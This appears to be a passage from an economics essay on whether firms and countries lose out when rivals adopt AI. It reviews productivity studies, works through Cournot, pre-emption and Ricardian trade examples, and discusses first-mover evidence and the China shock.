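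McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for this pattern in US manufacturing, using Census Bureau surveys of AI use in 2017 and 2021. The systems were mostly predictive, such as cameras that learn to spot defects, rather than chatbots. Plants that used more AI were less productive in the short run, with total factor productivity 1.33% lower for a one-standard-deviation increase on an index of AI use. Early adopters that survived this dip tended to grow faster over the following years. Among younger plants, the same increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021.

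The losses were more than an accounting effect. Factories that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well before. A long-established manufacturer that hurries to match a rival could therefore damage its own production at first. The study does not show when the losses would end, because the economists did not know exactly when each plant had adopted AI.

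Advocates of early adoption can argue that the results for chatbots are weak because firms are still in the dip of the J-curve. The Danish survey gives this some support, since 26% of the new AI-related tasks consisted of integrating chatbots into the workplace. But Baslandze and colleagues found that the typical firm had bought little new equipment or other capital because of AI, unlike in earlier waves of technology. Staff time spent redesigning work would not count as capital, so the J-curve may still apply to some of these firms. A firm that has bought subscriptions and changed nothing else has not made that investment, and has no particular reason to expect output to rise later.

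### Better firms adopt first

A simple comparison of firms with and without AI would exaggerate AI's effect. In Britain, firms that use AI were more productive, larger and better-paying than others, and their productivity was growing faster in 2025. Some of that growth may come from AI, but well-run firms tend to adopt new tools early and would probably have been ahead anyway. Comparisons of workers have the same problem. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, found that Americans who use AI at work are more likely to already hold good jobs.

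The customer support study avoids much of this problem by following agents at one company, but it provides little evidence about companies that chose not to buy an assistant. METR's random assignment removes the problem for the tasks that developers submitted, but it could not control which tasks they submitted, and by late 2025 that had become the larger difficulty.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared the same people's pay before and after ChatGPT appeared, so permanent differences in ability cancel out. They checked that users and non-users had been on similar paths beforehand. They also repeated the comparison using only differences in use that came from employers' policies, and still found no effect. It helped this second comparison that many similar firms had made different choices. A firm's age, size, productivity and other observable features explained just 1.3% of the variation in whether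 it encouraged chatbots within an occupation.

McElheran and colleagues found that manufacturing plants that adopted AI had 1.33% lower productivity. Stronger plants were more likely to adopt, which suggests that the true early loss was larger. To correct for this, they used differences in adoption that depended on whether a lack of AI skills had held a plant back, and the estimated loss rose to about 44%. This estimate applies only to plants on the margin of adopting, and they do not treat it as typical. It also depends on AI skills affecting productivity only through AI, which is hard to be sure of because a plant that can hire data specialists probably differs in other ways.

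Yotzov and colleagues avoided the comparison by asking executives how AI had affected their own firms. An executive can in principle discount the effects of a good year for exports or a new factory. But few firms have run a trial to measure AI's effect, and an answer of "no effect" may sometimes mean that nobody has checked.

### Whether results from older models still apply

Most of this evidence comes from AI systems that firms would no longer choose. The Danish records end in December 2024 and the manufacturing data on AI use end in 2021, while the length of software tasks that AI can complete is doubling within months by METR's measure. METR believes that developers were getting more help from AI by early 2026, so the 19% slowdown in its first trial is out of date as a guide to programming and a poor reason not to buy coding tools now.

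Evidence about organisations goes out of date more slowly. A better model can write code faster, but the formula for bottlenecks still applies, and customers do not order more because a supplier's staff use a better model. Executives in the four-country survey reported on three years in which models improved a great deal, and nine in ten saw no effect on sales per employee. This is some evidence that better models alone do not raise a firm's productivity. However, the survey ended in January 2026, so it does not cover the effects of newer systems.

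More capable systems could also remove some of the bottlenecks, for example by reviewing the code that other systems write. The figures so far could not show this, because few firms had such systems for long enough. A company deciding today would learn more from giving some of its teams a current tool and comparing them with the rest than from any published average. It should run the comparison soon, since METR found that developers who get used to AI become unwilling to work without it.

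### The gap by sector

The table shows how large a gap between adopters and similar non-adopters the evidence supports. The figures for time saved come from Lazer and colleagues. The figures for British firms come from Yotzov and colleagues and are averages over all firms in each sector, including those without AI. The last column is a judgement based on these figures and the other studies.

| Sector | US workers who save at least an hour a week | Evidence on output | Supported gap in firm productivity |
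|---|---|---|---|
| Software and information | 74% | British firms report a gain of 0.8% over three years; METR's developers took 4% to 18% less time in late 2025 | About 1% so far, probably rising |
| Professional services | 50% | British firms report a gain of 0.5% | Between 0.5% and 1% |
| Customer support | No separate figure | 15% more problems resolved per hour at one company | Large for the task, small for most firms |
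| Manufacturing | No separate figure | Early losses, then faster growth at younger plants | Negative at first, especially at older plants |
| Hospitality | 20% | British executives expect much smaller gains than in information firms | Close to zero |

A large productivity gain on one task can save a company little labour if few of its staff do that task. If support agents make up 10% of a firm's staff and resolve 15% more problems per hour, the firm saves at most about 1.5% of its labour. A company that only does customer support could save ten times as much.

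In the decision rule, b is the yearly gain from adopting AI regardless of what rivals do. For a firm with sales of $10 million, the average adopter's gain of 0.4% is worth $40,000 a year in sales, and less in profit. That may cover a few subscriptions, but it would not pay for rebuilding the firm's procedures quickly. The executives' forecast for the next three years would raise the figure to between $140,000 and $230,000, which could justify much more spending if their expectations about AI prove more accurate than those of McKinsey's respondents.

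## When a rival firm's adoption cuts your profits

The average firm that uses AI has so far gained too little to threaten its competitors much, but some firms have gained several times the average. Their competitors need to know how much profit they could lose and whether catching up is worth the cost. Economists often study such questions with the Cournot model, in which two firms each choose how much to produce.

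### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms sell identical goods. The price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they sell, and each unit costs $40 to make. Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most given the other's output, which works out at

q = (100 − 2c + r) / 3

where c is the firm's own cost per unit and r is its rival's. The firm's yearly profit is q². With both costs at $40, each firm sells 20 units at $60 and earns $400.

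A new AI system can cut a firm's unit cost to $28. If only your rival adopts it, the rival expands to 28 units and the price falls to $56. You cut back to 16 units and earn $256, while the rival earns $784. If you both adopt, you each sell 24 units at $52 and earn $576. The table shows your yearly profit before you pay for the system.

| | Rival does not adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| You do not adopt | $400 | $256 |
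| You adopt | $784 | $576 |

Adopting raises your profit by $384 if the rival has not adopted and by $320 if it has. If the system costs less than $320 a year, each firm earns more by adopting, whether or not the other does. But if it costs more than $176, you both end up with less than the $400 you would have earned if neither had adopted. At a cost of $250, for instance, each firm keeps $326. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm gains by adopting whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if neither did.

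In the decision rule, b is $176 and L is $144, so the dilemma arises when adoption costs between $176 (b) and $320 (b + L). If it costs between $320 and $384, only one firm adopts. The other loses $144 a year to its rival, but it still does better not to adopt, because adopting would cost it more than it would bring in.

Buyers benefit from the firms' dilemma. When both firms adopt, the price falls from $60 to $52, and consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, rises by $352. If adoption costs each firm $250, the two firms together lose $148, so society as a whole gains $204. This net gain stays positive for any cost per firm between $176 and $320.

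One more firm can still adopt than is best for society. *Timing of Technology Adoption and Product Market Competition* (Milliou and Petrakis, 2009) explains that part of what a second adopter gains is business it takes back from the first. In the example, the second adoption is worth $320 to the firm but only $296 to society. If the system costs $310, the second firm will buy it even though society would be better off without the purchase.

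The example also ignores what happens to the workers. HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?* describes a 2026 model in which competing firms automate so much that they all suffer, because people who lose their jobs buy less. Agreements to limit job cuts collapse because each firm profits from breaking them. Of six policies tested, only a tax on automation worked. The model's result depends on displaced workers not finding comparable work soon. If they do, the lower prices in the Cournot example are a better guide to the likely outcome.

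### Firms that compete less directly

Few rivals sell identical goods. Milliou and Petrakis measure how close two products are with a number γ (gamma), which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. A firm's output then becomes

q = [2(100 − c) − γ(100 − r)] / (4 − γ²)

and its profit is again q². When γ is 0, the rival's cost r drops out of the formula altogether. Two driving schools at opposite ends of a country are in this position, and neither has anything to fear from the other's software. The table repeats the example for three values of γ, rounded to the nearest dollar.

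| Products | Neither adopts | Only the rival adopts | Both adopt | Gain when both adopt (b) | Loss from being behind (L) | Gain from catching up (b + L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical (γ = 1) | $400 | $256 | $576 | $176 | $144 | $320 |
| Partly similar (γ = 0.5) | $576 | $502 | $829 | $253 | $74 | $328 |
| Separate markets (γ = 0) | $900 | $900 | $1,296 | $396 | $0 | $396 |

The firms in separate markets gain the most from adopting, even though one firm's adoption doesn't cut another's profits. Each has a whole market to itself, so it saves $12 per unit on more units. Closer competition increases the share of the gain that comes from avoiding a loss, but it doesn't necessarily increase the total gain. An adviser who points only to fierce competition therefore hasn't shown that a firm should hurry.

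When competition is fiercest, a late adopter may gain nothing by catching up. Suppose the two firms sell identical goods and compete by cutting prices instead of choosing quantities. At first both charge $40 and earn nothing. The first adopter can charge just under $40, take the whole market and earn about $720. If the second firm then adopts, the price falls to $28 and both earn nothing again, so the second firm has no reason to spend money on adopting. Milliou and Petrakis find that the second firm always adopts later under price competition than under quantity competition.

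All these examples assume that AI cuts unit costs by 30%, which is far more than the typical firm has achieved. If you and a rival sell identical goods and compete on quantity, the rival would have to cut its costs by about 16% to reduce your profit by a fifth. If its costs fell by 0.4%, roughly the average productivity gain that adopters have reported so far, you would lose about 0.5% of your profit.

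A firm can also lose market share without losing work. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models an expensive law firm and a cheaper challenger that compete for clients who are willing to switch. When AI improves the challenger's service, the expensive firm does best to raise its prices and give up some of those clients. If its share of outside legal work falls from 50% to 45% while the market grows by 12%, its lawyers bill slightly more hours than before.

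### Racing to adopt first

So far the firms have only decided whether to adopt. Deciding when to adopt is harder if the technology is getting cheaper, because a firm that waits pays less but may give its rival a lead. We now assume that the AI system's cost is a single payment, which falls from $4,400 today to $1,000 in five years and hardly at all after that, and we ignore interest. Each year until the second firm adopts, the first adopter earns $784 and the other earns $256, a difference of $528. The last column of the table subtracts the extra amount the first adopter paid for adopting early.

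| First adoption | Cost at that date | First adopter's lead over a rival that follows in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $4,400 | −$760 |
| Year 1 | $3,112 | $0 |
| Year 2 | $2,280 | $304 |
| Year 3 | $1,680 | $376 |
| Year 4 | $1,330 | $198 |

In Reinganum's model, both firms commit to their adoption dates in advance. The first adopter gives up $384 for every year it waits, so it should wait as long as another year's delay saves more than that. Waiting from year 2 to year 3 saves $600, but waiting one more year saves only $350, so it adopts in year 3. The second firm gives up only $320 a year and waits until year 5. Although the firms start out identical, the first finishes $376 ahead.

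Fudenberg and Tirole let the firms watch each other and change their plans. If one plans to adopt in year 3, the other does better to adopt a day earlier. The first firm can foresee this and would adopt a day before that. The same reasoning moves the date back to year 1, when the extra cost of going first cancels the whole advantage. The first adopter ends up $664 worse off than if it could safely have waited until year 3. The second firm still adopts in year 5, but it loses another $288 because it has faced a rival with lower costs for two more years.

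Buyers gain only $336 from those two extra years of lower prices, so the race is a net loss for society too. Milliou and Petrakis also find that pre-emption can make the first firm adopt too early when products are close substitutes, and they recommend a tax in that case. They recommend a subsidy when firms can commit to their adoption dates, because the first adopter then moves too late.

How far this describes real markets depends on how quickly firms notice and respond to each other. Some of the best evidence for pre-emption that Hoppe reports comes from American daily newspapers that bought offset printing presses in the 1960s. In cities where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy a press, as we would expect if papers bought presses partly to get ahead of each other. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that the number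 or order of earlier adopters mattered. Fudenberg and Tirole's result that pre-emption makes profits equal holds for two firms but does not generally hold for larger groups. Most firms that buy AI have more than one competitor.

### What a firm gains by waiting

A later system may also be better. Suppose your rival has already cut its unit cost to $28, and you can do the same today. A system going on sale in a year, at the same price, would cut your cost to $22. You can only afford to reorganise your business once. Waiting costs you $320 in the first year, since you earn $256 instead of $576. After that you earn $784 a year instead of $576, so you recover the $320 before the end of your second year with the new system. You would have less reason to wait if you could switch systems cheaply, or if your rival was about to upgrade too.

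Hoppe describes research which found that uncertainty about future improvements discouraged makers of printed circuit boards from adopting technology already on sale. Firms with more skills and knowledge were less inclined to adopt early, perhaps because they could learn more by waiting.

Waiting is also useful when a firm doesn't know whether a technology works. The economist Richard Jensen modelled a firm that collects evidence and adopts only once it is confident enough. Suppose a firm thinks a tool is as likely to be good as bad, and that a trial succeeds three times in four with a good tool but only once in four with a bad one. After two successes in three trials, the firm should be 75% confident that the tool is good. Whether that is enough depends on how much a failure would cost. A firm learns nothing by letting time pass, so Jensen's argument supports running small trials before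 adopting.

A firm can leave some of the testing to its rivals. In one of Hoppe's own models, everyone finds out whether a technology works as soon as the first firm adopts it. If success is likely, the firms race to be first. If it is unlikely enough, each prefers to let the other take the risk, and the second to adopt does better. A slightly lower chance of success can even leave both firms better off, because each then waits for the other instead of racing wastefully to adopt first. But a firm can learn from a rival only what it can observe. It may see the rival's new chatbot without finding out how many staff have to correct its answers.

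### The record of first movers

Research on companies that launched new products gives mixed support to moving first. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviews the evidence and identifies three main sources of advantage for a first mover: gaining a technological lead through experience or patents, buying up scarce resources, and winning customers who would find it costly to switch. Later firms have advantages too, because they can copy what the first mover paid to learn, wait until the technology and the market are clearer, and enter with a newer technology while the first mover is slow to change.

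Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, showed how easily researchers could overlook failures. Earlier studies had relied on databases of surviving companies, many of which described themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead examined published records of about 500 brands. In the 36 product categories they calculated results for, 47% of the pioneers had failed, their average market share was 10%, and only 11% were still market leaders. For example, MITS sold a personal computer in 1975, but by the time of the study the leader was IBM, which had entered in 1981.

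The companies that led these markets during early growth entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years after in markets that began after the Second World War. Only 8% of these early leaders failed. That comparison is unfair to the pioneers, because Golder and Tellis selected the early leaders for their success but counted all pioneers, including those that failed. The study is therefore stronger evidence that moving first is risky than that moving later is safe.

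Market share can also mislead, since a company may pay more for its lead than the lead is worth. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2003 study in which pioneers earned lower profits on average over the long run. In another study, European mobile operators that had pioneered 2G networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when 3G arrived. Companies that build their procedures around one generation of AI could lose their lead in the same way. Marvin Lieberman, who co-wrote the 1988 review, now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", although he thinks small start-ups have little choice but to pioneer a market or a niche.

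### Tools anyone can buy

How long an adopter stays ahead depends largely on whether its rivals can buy the same advantage. Jay Barney, a professor of strategic management at the University of Utah, argues that they usually can. He told Carrier Management (2025) that every firm will have to respond to AI, but that "AI will not be a source of competitive advantage". Both claims hold in the Cournot example, where each firm has to adopt to avoid earning $256, but neither is ahead once both have adopted.

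*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) makes the opposite case, arguing that the gap grows because firms with plenty of data keep improving their models while late starters have little data to begin with. It also cites research finding that an American manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. This suggests that firms don't easily copy each other's methods, even when they can buy the same machines, but it doesn't show that data is the reason. Many firms can use the same data at once, so data protects a lead only if its owner can keep it from others.

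A useful test is to ask what a rival would still lack if it bought the same software. An insurer that has trained a model on its own claims history would keep an advantage, because rivals can't buy that data. An accountancy firm whose system holds ten years of its clients' records might keep one too, because moving the records would be inconvenient. An online marketplace has network effects, meaning each new user makes it more valuable to the others, so a competitor with identical software would still have to persuade buyers and sellers to move. A company that has given its staff a popular chatbot has none of these protections. Its staff may still use the chatbot better than a rival's do, and an article from LSE argues that the more lasting advantages come from combining technical tools with such skills.

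In the decision rule, these differences determine D, the length of the gap. For a tool bought from a vendor, D may be little more than the time to install the software and train people, but it can be much longer when customers or data accumulate with use.

### McKinsey's forecast for 2030

In 2018, McKinsey warned, based on a simulation, that companies without AI could lose around 20% of their cash flow by 2030. The simulation used surveys that asked executives, among other things, how they expected AI to affect their profits. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, early adopters expected about half of their profit growth to come from taking business from competitors. If they were too optimistic about AI, the simulation probably overstated other companies' losses.

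The forecast is also vague about who is at risk. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Notes from the AI frontier*, the group that loses 20% of its cash flow includes companies that use AI but have not "fully absorbed" five kinds of it by 2030. In the magazine version, Harvard Business Review's *How competition is driving AI's rapid adoption*, the losers are companies that invest little or nothing in AI. Some of them have "major capability issues" and might lose that much with or without AI.

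McKinsey expected the leaders to double their cash flow by 2030, but said they might lose money on AI for the first five to seven years. It also expected the laggards' losses to come last. A lack of visible damage in 2026 therefore doesn't disprove the forecast, though it means companies have had to take the forecast largely on trust.

The adoption forecast can be checked sooner. McKinsey put the share of companies using AI at 33% in 2018 and expected about 70% by 2030. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a US Census Bureau survey, found that 18% of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms employed 32% of workers, and 57% of the firms used AI in three or fewer parts of the business. The four-country survey of executives, which defines AI more broadly, already puts the share of firms using it at 69%. Going by the Census figures, many small firms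 still have few competitors that use AI, so they have little to catch up with.

The timing of the advice has held up less well. In 2018 MIT Sloan Management Review told companies to start adopting AI at scale within three years, so most would have finished their plans before ChatGPT existed. Companies that followed the advice may have gained experience and better-organised data, but they paid for systems much less capable than those a late starter could buy in 2023. McElheran and colleagues also found that American factories using AI in that period lost productivity at first.

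### What has happened to firms that did not adopt

*Adopt or Be Undercut* (2026) argues that non-adopters will eventually go out of business because, once some firms have used AI to cut costs, their costs become the industry standard and company directors have a duty to match them. This doesn't follow for every firm. In the Cournot example, the firm with higher costs still earned $256, and if adopting had cost more than $320 a year, not adopting would have been its best choice. It would have to close only if $256 did not cover its fixed costs.

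Large American companies that use AI extensively tend to be more profitable. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compared profit margins within the same sector and year from 2016 to 2025, and found no statistically significant difference between companies with limited or moderate AI use and those with almost none. Only companies that had integrated AI deeply had higher margins, by 15% outside the technology sector and 2.6% within it. The paper includes the caveat that the companies with the most to gain may have adopted AI more aggressively. *AI Trade and Firm Dynamics* (Gozen, Gunes and Karaca, 2025) also found higher sales at American firms that hired people with AI skills, especially among exporters. Neither result shows that the adopters took their extra income from rivals.

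The evidence that firms lose out when rivals adopt is clearer for industrial robots. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) covers 55,390 French manufacturers, 598 of which adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters took on more workers, but at their competitors' expense. According to Robohub, hours worked at the adopters rose by 10.9%, while a 20-percentage-point increase in robot use was associated with a 3.2% fall in industry employment. Robots are expensive and the adopters were unusually large, so a small firm could not easily have followed them, whereas a chatbot subscription is much easier to match.

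Generative AI has already displaced some image sellers. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an online image marketplace before and after AI-generated images appeared. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the total number of images for sale soared, while the number made without AI fell sharply. Buyers preferred the AI images and had more variety. As in the Cournot example, customers gained and producers who did not adopt lost business, but here rivals could take that business without a factory or sales force.

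*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* studied Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, after the launch of a prominent image generator. Most artists there did not adopt AI as a main tool. Illustrators among them posted much less than before, and illustrations received fewer bookmarks. Comic artists were less affected because the generator was a poorer substitute for their work, which needs a consistent style from one picture to the next.

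## When another country's productivity growth makes yours poorer

Krugman argued in his 1994 essay that one country's productivity growth mostly doesn't make others poorer, because a country's living standards depend almost entirely on its own productivity. Governments often assume that countries lose income when others adopt AI, just as a firm can lose profit when its rival does. Krugman was answering politicians who blamed unemployment and slow growth on foreign competition, but his argument applies equally to AI. If he is right, a country that adopts AI slowly misses out on gains of its own, but its neighbours' faster adoption does it little further harm.

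### Why a country is not like a company

A country does not go out of business the way a company does when it cannot pay its workers, suppliers and bondholders, and its trade balance is a poor guide to how well it is doing. Mexico ran huge trade surpluses in the 1980s because foreigners had stopped lending to it and it still had to pay interest on its debts. It ran large deficits after 1990, when investors regained confidence and sent money in.

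Companies sell almost everything they make to outsiders, but when Krugman was writing, US exports were only about 10% of the value the economy produced. Americans were therefore mostly producing goods and services for each other.

Krugman accepted that foreign competition could hurt a country through its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. If a country has to keep cutting its export prices to sell abroad, its people may produce more each year and still be able to buy less. To see whether this had happened in the US, he compared real gross national product (GNP), which measures what Americans produce, with "command GNP", which values exports by the imports they pay for and so measures what Americans can buy. Between 1973 and 1990, output per hour grew by 0.73% a year and purchasing power per hour by 0.65%, a gap of about 1.4% over the 17 years. Purchasing power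 had grown by 1.87% a year between 1959 and 1973, and 91% of the later slowdown came from slower productivity growth at home. Krugman found much the same in Europe and Japan.

Krugman (1994) warned that the fear of foreign rivals could distort public spending. US guidelines for research funding had begun to stress competitiveness, which favoured manufacturers because they sell on world markets. But most Americans worked in services, where lagging productivity had held back living standards the most. A government that promoted AI mainly in industries with foreign rivals could repeat the mistake by helping car factories before hospitals and schools.

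*The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness* replies that policymakers never understood competitiveness quite as Krugman assumed. A minister who wants AI to make the country "competitive" may only mean that productivity should rise. That aim is sensible, but it doesn't justify rushing just because other countries are.

### A two-country example

Economists often study these questions with a model that dates back to David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century. Suppose two countries, Home and Foreign, have 100 workers each, and people in both spend half their income on good A and half on good B. In a year, a Home worker can make 2 units of A or 1 of B, and a Foreign worker can make 1 unit of A or 2 of B.

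Without trade, each country assigns half its workers to each good. Home consumes 100 A and 50 B, and Foreign consumes 50 A and 100 B. With trade, Home makes only A, because it gives up half a unit of B for each unit of A, whereas Foreign would give up two. Foreign makes only B. Together they produce 200 of each good, one A trades for one B, and each country consumes 100 of each.

Now suppose AI doubles what a Foreign worker can make of B, from 2 units to 4. Foreign makes 400 B and the price of B halves. Home still makes 200 A, keeps 100 and trades the rest for 200 B. Home is richer than before without adopting AI, even though it has fallen behind in productivity. Foreign also consumes 100 A and 200 B, so the two countries share the gain equally.

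Suppose instead that AI raises what a Foreign worker can make of A from 1 unit to 4, while B stays at 2. Both countries now give up 2 A to make one B. Neither can offer the other a better deal than the other can get at home, so comparative advantage disappears and trade stops. Home goes back to consuming 100 A and 50 B, while Foreign consumes 200 A and 100 B. Home's workers all have jobs and produce as much per hour as before, but they can no longer buy B from Foreign for less than 2 A each.

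The table shows the results for other levels of Foreign's productivity in A. The last column gives real income, measured as the square root of the product of A and B, which starts at 100.

| A per Foreign worker | Home consumes | Foreign consumes | Home's real income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 A, 100 B | 100 A, 100 B | 100 |
| 2 | 100 A, 100 B | 100 A, 100 B | 100 |
| 3 | 100 A, 67 B | 150 A, 100 B | 82 |
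| 4 | 100 A, 50 B | 200 A, 100 B | 71 |
| 6 | 150 A, 50 B | 300 A, 100 B | 87 |
| 8 | 200 A, 50 B | 400 A, 100 B | 100 |

As long as Foreign can make no more than 2 units of A per worker, it still does best by making only B, so nothing changes. Above 2, it makes some of its own A and charges more for its B. Home's loss is greatest at 4, when neither country has a comparative advantage. Above 4, the countries swap roles, and Home makes B and buys A cheaply from Foreign. At 8, Home is as well off as it was at the start, and any further growth in Foreign's productivity in A makes Home richer.

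To apply the decision rule, suppose Home can also adopt AI, which would double its output of A. If Foreign makes 4 A per worker, adopting would raise Home's real income from 71 to 141. Of that 70-point gain, 41 points (b) are an improvement on Home's original income of 100, and 29 points (L) are the loss it avoids. If Foreign has instead doubled its output of B, that progress has already raised Home's income to 141 without adoption. L is then −41, but a competitive argument requires a positive L.

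Home's consumption never falls below 100 A and 50 B, because it can always make that much for itself. A foreign rival can therefore take away only a country's gains from trade. *The Global Welfare Impact of China* (di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang, 2014) cites an estimate that the median gain from trade among 75 countries is 4.5% of income, ranging from 0.5% to 12.2%. On those figures, the median country could lose about 4% of its income. It might lose more for a time, since reopening closed factories takes time. These losses are still much smaller than Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests, at least for income.

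### Samuelson's challenge to other economists

Samuelson (2004) used a more elaborate version of this example in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* to correct economists who said that a country's winners from free trade must gain more than its losers lose. *An Elder Challenges Outsourcing's Orthodoxy* (Lohr, 2004) reported that Samuelson's targets included Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. In Samuelson's version, China starts with ten times as many workers as the United States and a tenth of its productivity. When China becomes much better at making America's export, trade stops and American income per person halves. The loss lasts as long as neither country's technology changes.

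Samuelson called this example "overdramatic". In an appendix he gave a milder one, in which trade increases. The United States makes good 1, China makes good 2, and both make good 3. China's productivity in good 3 then doubles, and the United States stops making it. Measured in units of good 1, Americans pay the same for good 3 as before. But Chinese workers can now earn twice as much by making good 3, so the price of good 2 doubles. Americans spend a third of their income on good 2, so their real income falls by 20.6%. The loss comes from the higher price of good 2, which Americans were already importing, so consumers who looked only at the industry that moved abroad would miss it.

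He did not conclude that countries should put up tariffs, and warned that a democracy that tries to protect itself often ends up "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot".

Sha and Hughes, in *New Thinking in International Trade*, record a 2006 conference where Samuelson and others debated the argument. Samuelson thought American innovation had lowered English living standards between 1880 and 1920, but that the growth of Japan and its neighbours had not lowered American ones. Phillip Swagel, then at the American Enterprise Institute, accepted the theory but said China's rise had in practice greatly benefited American consumers through cheaper goods. Edward Graham, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, warned against basing policy on a theory that a later one might replace. His caution is fair, but it applies equally to the theory that free trade benefits every country.

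### Industries that are hard to win back

Ralph Gomory, a former director of research at IBM, and the economist William Baumol gave a different reason why one country's progress can harm another. They studied industries with economies of scale, in which a firm has to be large to be efficient. England will never make wine as well as Portugal because it has less sun, but no such natural advantage determines which country makes cars or aircraft. A war or a single far-sighted entrepreneur may give one country a start, and the size of its industry then keeps newcomers out.

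Suppose an aircraft maker has fixed costs of $10 billion a year and spends a further $50 million to build each plane. If it sells 500 planes a year, its average cost is $70 million per plane. A foreign newcomer with the same fixed costs may have better workers who can build each plane for $40 million, but if it sells only 50 a year, its average cost is $240 million. The established firm keeps the market even though the newcomer's workers are more productive.

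Many ways of dividing industries among countries are therefore stable, and Gomory and Baumol found that those best for one country tend to be poor for its trading partner. A rich country gains when a very poor partner develops. But once the partner reaches a certain level of development, still well below the rich country's, each further industry it acquires harms the rich country. They concluded that the United States would benefit from progress in India and Indonesia but should stay as far ahead as possible of France, Germany and Japan. Sha and Hughes record that Gomory and Baumol still preferred trade to isolation and wanted to respond by raising productivity at home. Baumol added that two centuries of extraordinary growth would probably far outweigh any losses from trade.

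This is the best economic support for the idea that a rival country's gain does you lasting harm. It applies more to AI development than to adoption. Training a frontier model, like designing an aircraft, costs a great deal before any customer pays. But a country's insurers can start using chatbots two years late and still buy the same ones as everyone else. Late adoption could do lasting harm if it made a country lose an industry with large economies of scale, for example if foreign aircraft makers used AI to cut their costs first and drove its own manufacturer out of business.

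### How China's growth affected other countries

China's recent growth is a good test of these theories, because a very large country became much more productive within a few decades. In *A Global View of Productivity Growth in China*, Hsieh and Ossa (2016) estimated how much productivity grew in each Chinese industry between 1995 and 2007, and used a model of world trade to calculate the effect of this growth alone. In the model, China's own real income more than tripled. Real incomes in the other large economies changed by between −0.2% and 0.2% over the whole period, and the average effect was about zero. An earlier draft put the average gain to China's trading partners at 0.1%, so even the sign depends on details of the model, but both figures are tiny.

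The effect was small partly because Chinese imports made up only 1.3% of spending, on average, in 2007. China's productivity growth also wasn't strongly biased towards the goods it exported or imported, so the benefits and losses to other countries roughly cancelled out.

di Giovanni and colleagues tested Samuelson's fear more directly. They simulated two futures in which China's average productivity grows by the same amount. In one, all its industries improve at the same rate. In the other, its weakest industries improve fastest, which a two-country model suggests should hurt the countries that are strong in them. But the average country gained 0.42% when China's weak industries caught up, and only 0.01% when all its industries grew equally.

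This is because countries have more than one trading partner. China was already good at making clothes, as many countries are, but weak in office and computing machinery, which few countries make well. As it caught up in machinery, it became more like the United States but less like the world's average supplier. Whether a rival's progress hurts you therefore depends on both how similar it is to you and what other countries can sell you.

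The three economists also compared the actual world with one in which China did not trade at all. Trade with China raised US income by 0.11%. Nine of the 75 countries lost income, mostly exporters of textiles and clothing. Honduras lost the most, at 0.27%. In general, countries gained less if they exported the same goods as China and more if they exported what China wanted to buy.

### Towns that lost their factories

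National averages can hide large local losses. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared American commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. Zones that specialised in goods such as toys, furniture and clothing faced much more competition from China than others. Changes in Americans' tastes might also have affected imports, so the paper used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's rise.

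Between 2000 and 2007, a zone more exposed to Chinese imports than three-quarters of the others lost an extra 4.5% of its manufacturing jobs compared with a zone less exposed than three-quarters, and the share of its people in work fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points. Chinese imports explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* puts the loss at 1.5 million to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, which is modest for the country but heavily concentrated in certain places.

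*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that, contrary to economists' expectations, most displaced workers neither moved away nor found other jobs. The growth of Chinese competition levelled off around 2010, but the exposed zones still had lower employment and incomes in 2019. About 86% of the fall in manufacturing employment was not offset by more jobs in other industries. Places with few graduates or a narrow range of industries suffered most.

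Comparisons between zones cannot show whether the country as a whole gained or lost. According to the trade models that Autor and colleagues cite, it gained slightly. But even when they used high estimates of what Americans saved from cheaper goods, a substantial share of zones seemed to have become poorer.

People in these places have good reason to fear productivity growth abroad, but adopting technology faster at home might not have saved their jobs. A furniture factory that automated to match Chinese prices could have kept its customers and still dismissed half its staff. Retraining workers or helping towns attract new employers would address the harm more directly than a national adoption target.

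### Unequal gains from AI

Most forecasts suggest that AI will increase incomes everywhere, but by different amounts. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Cerutti and colleagues estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Rich countries do more of the work that AI can help with, are better prepared to use it, and have better access to data and technology. If poorer countries improve their preparation and access, the gap narrows but probably does not close.

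The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* projects that AI could raise world trade by 34% to 37% and world output by 12% to 13% by 2040. If poorer countries fail to catch up in digital technology, incomes would rise by 14% in high-income countries and 8% in low-income ones. If they halve the gap in digital infrastructure and adopt AI more widely, incomes in low-income countries would rise by 15%.

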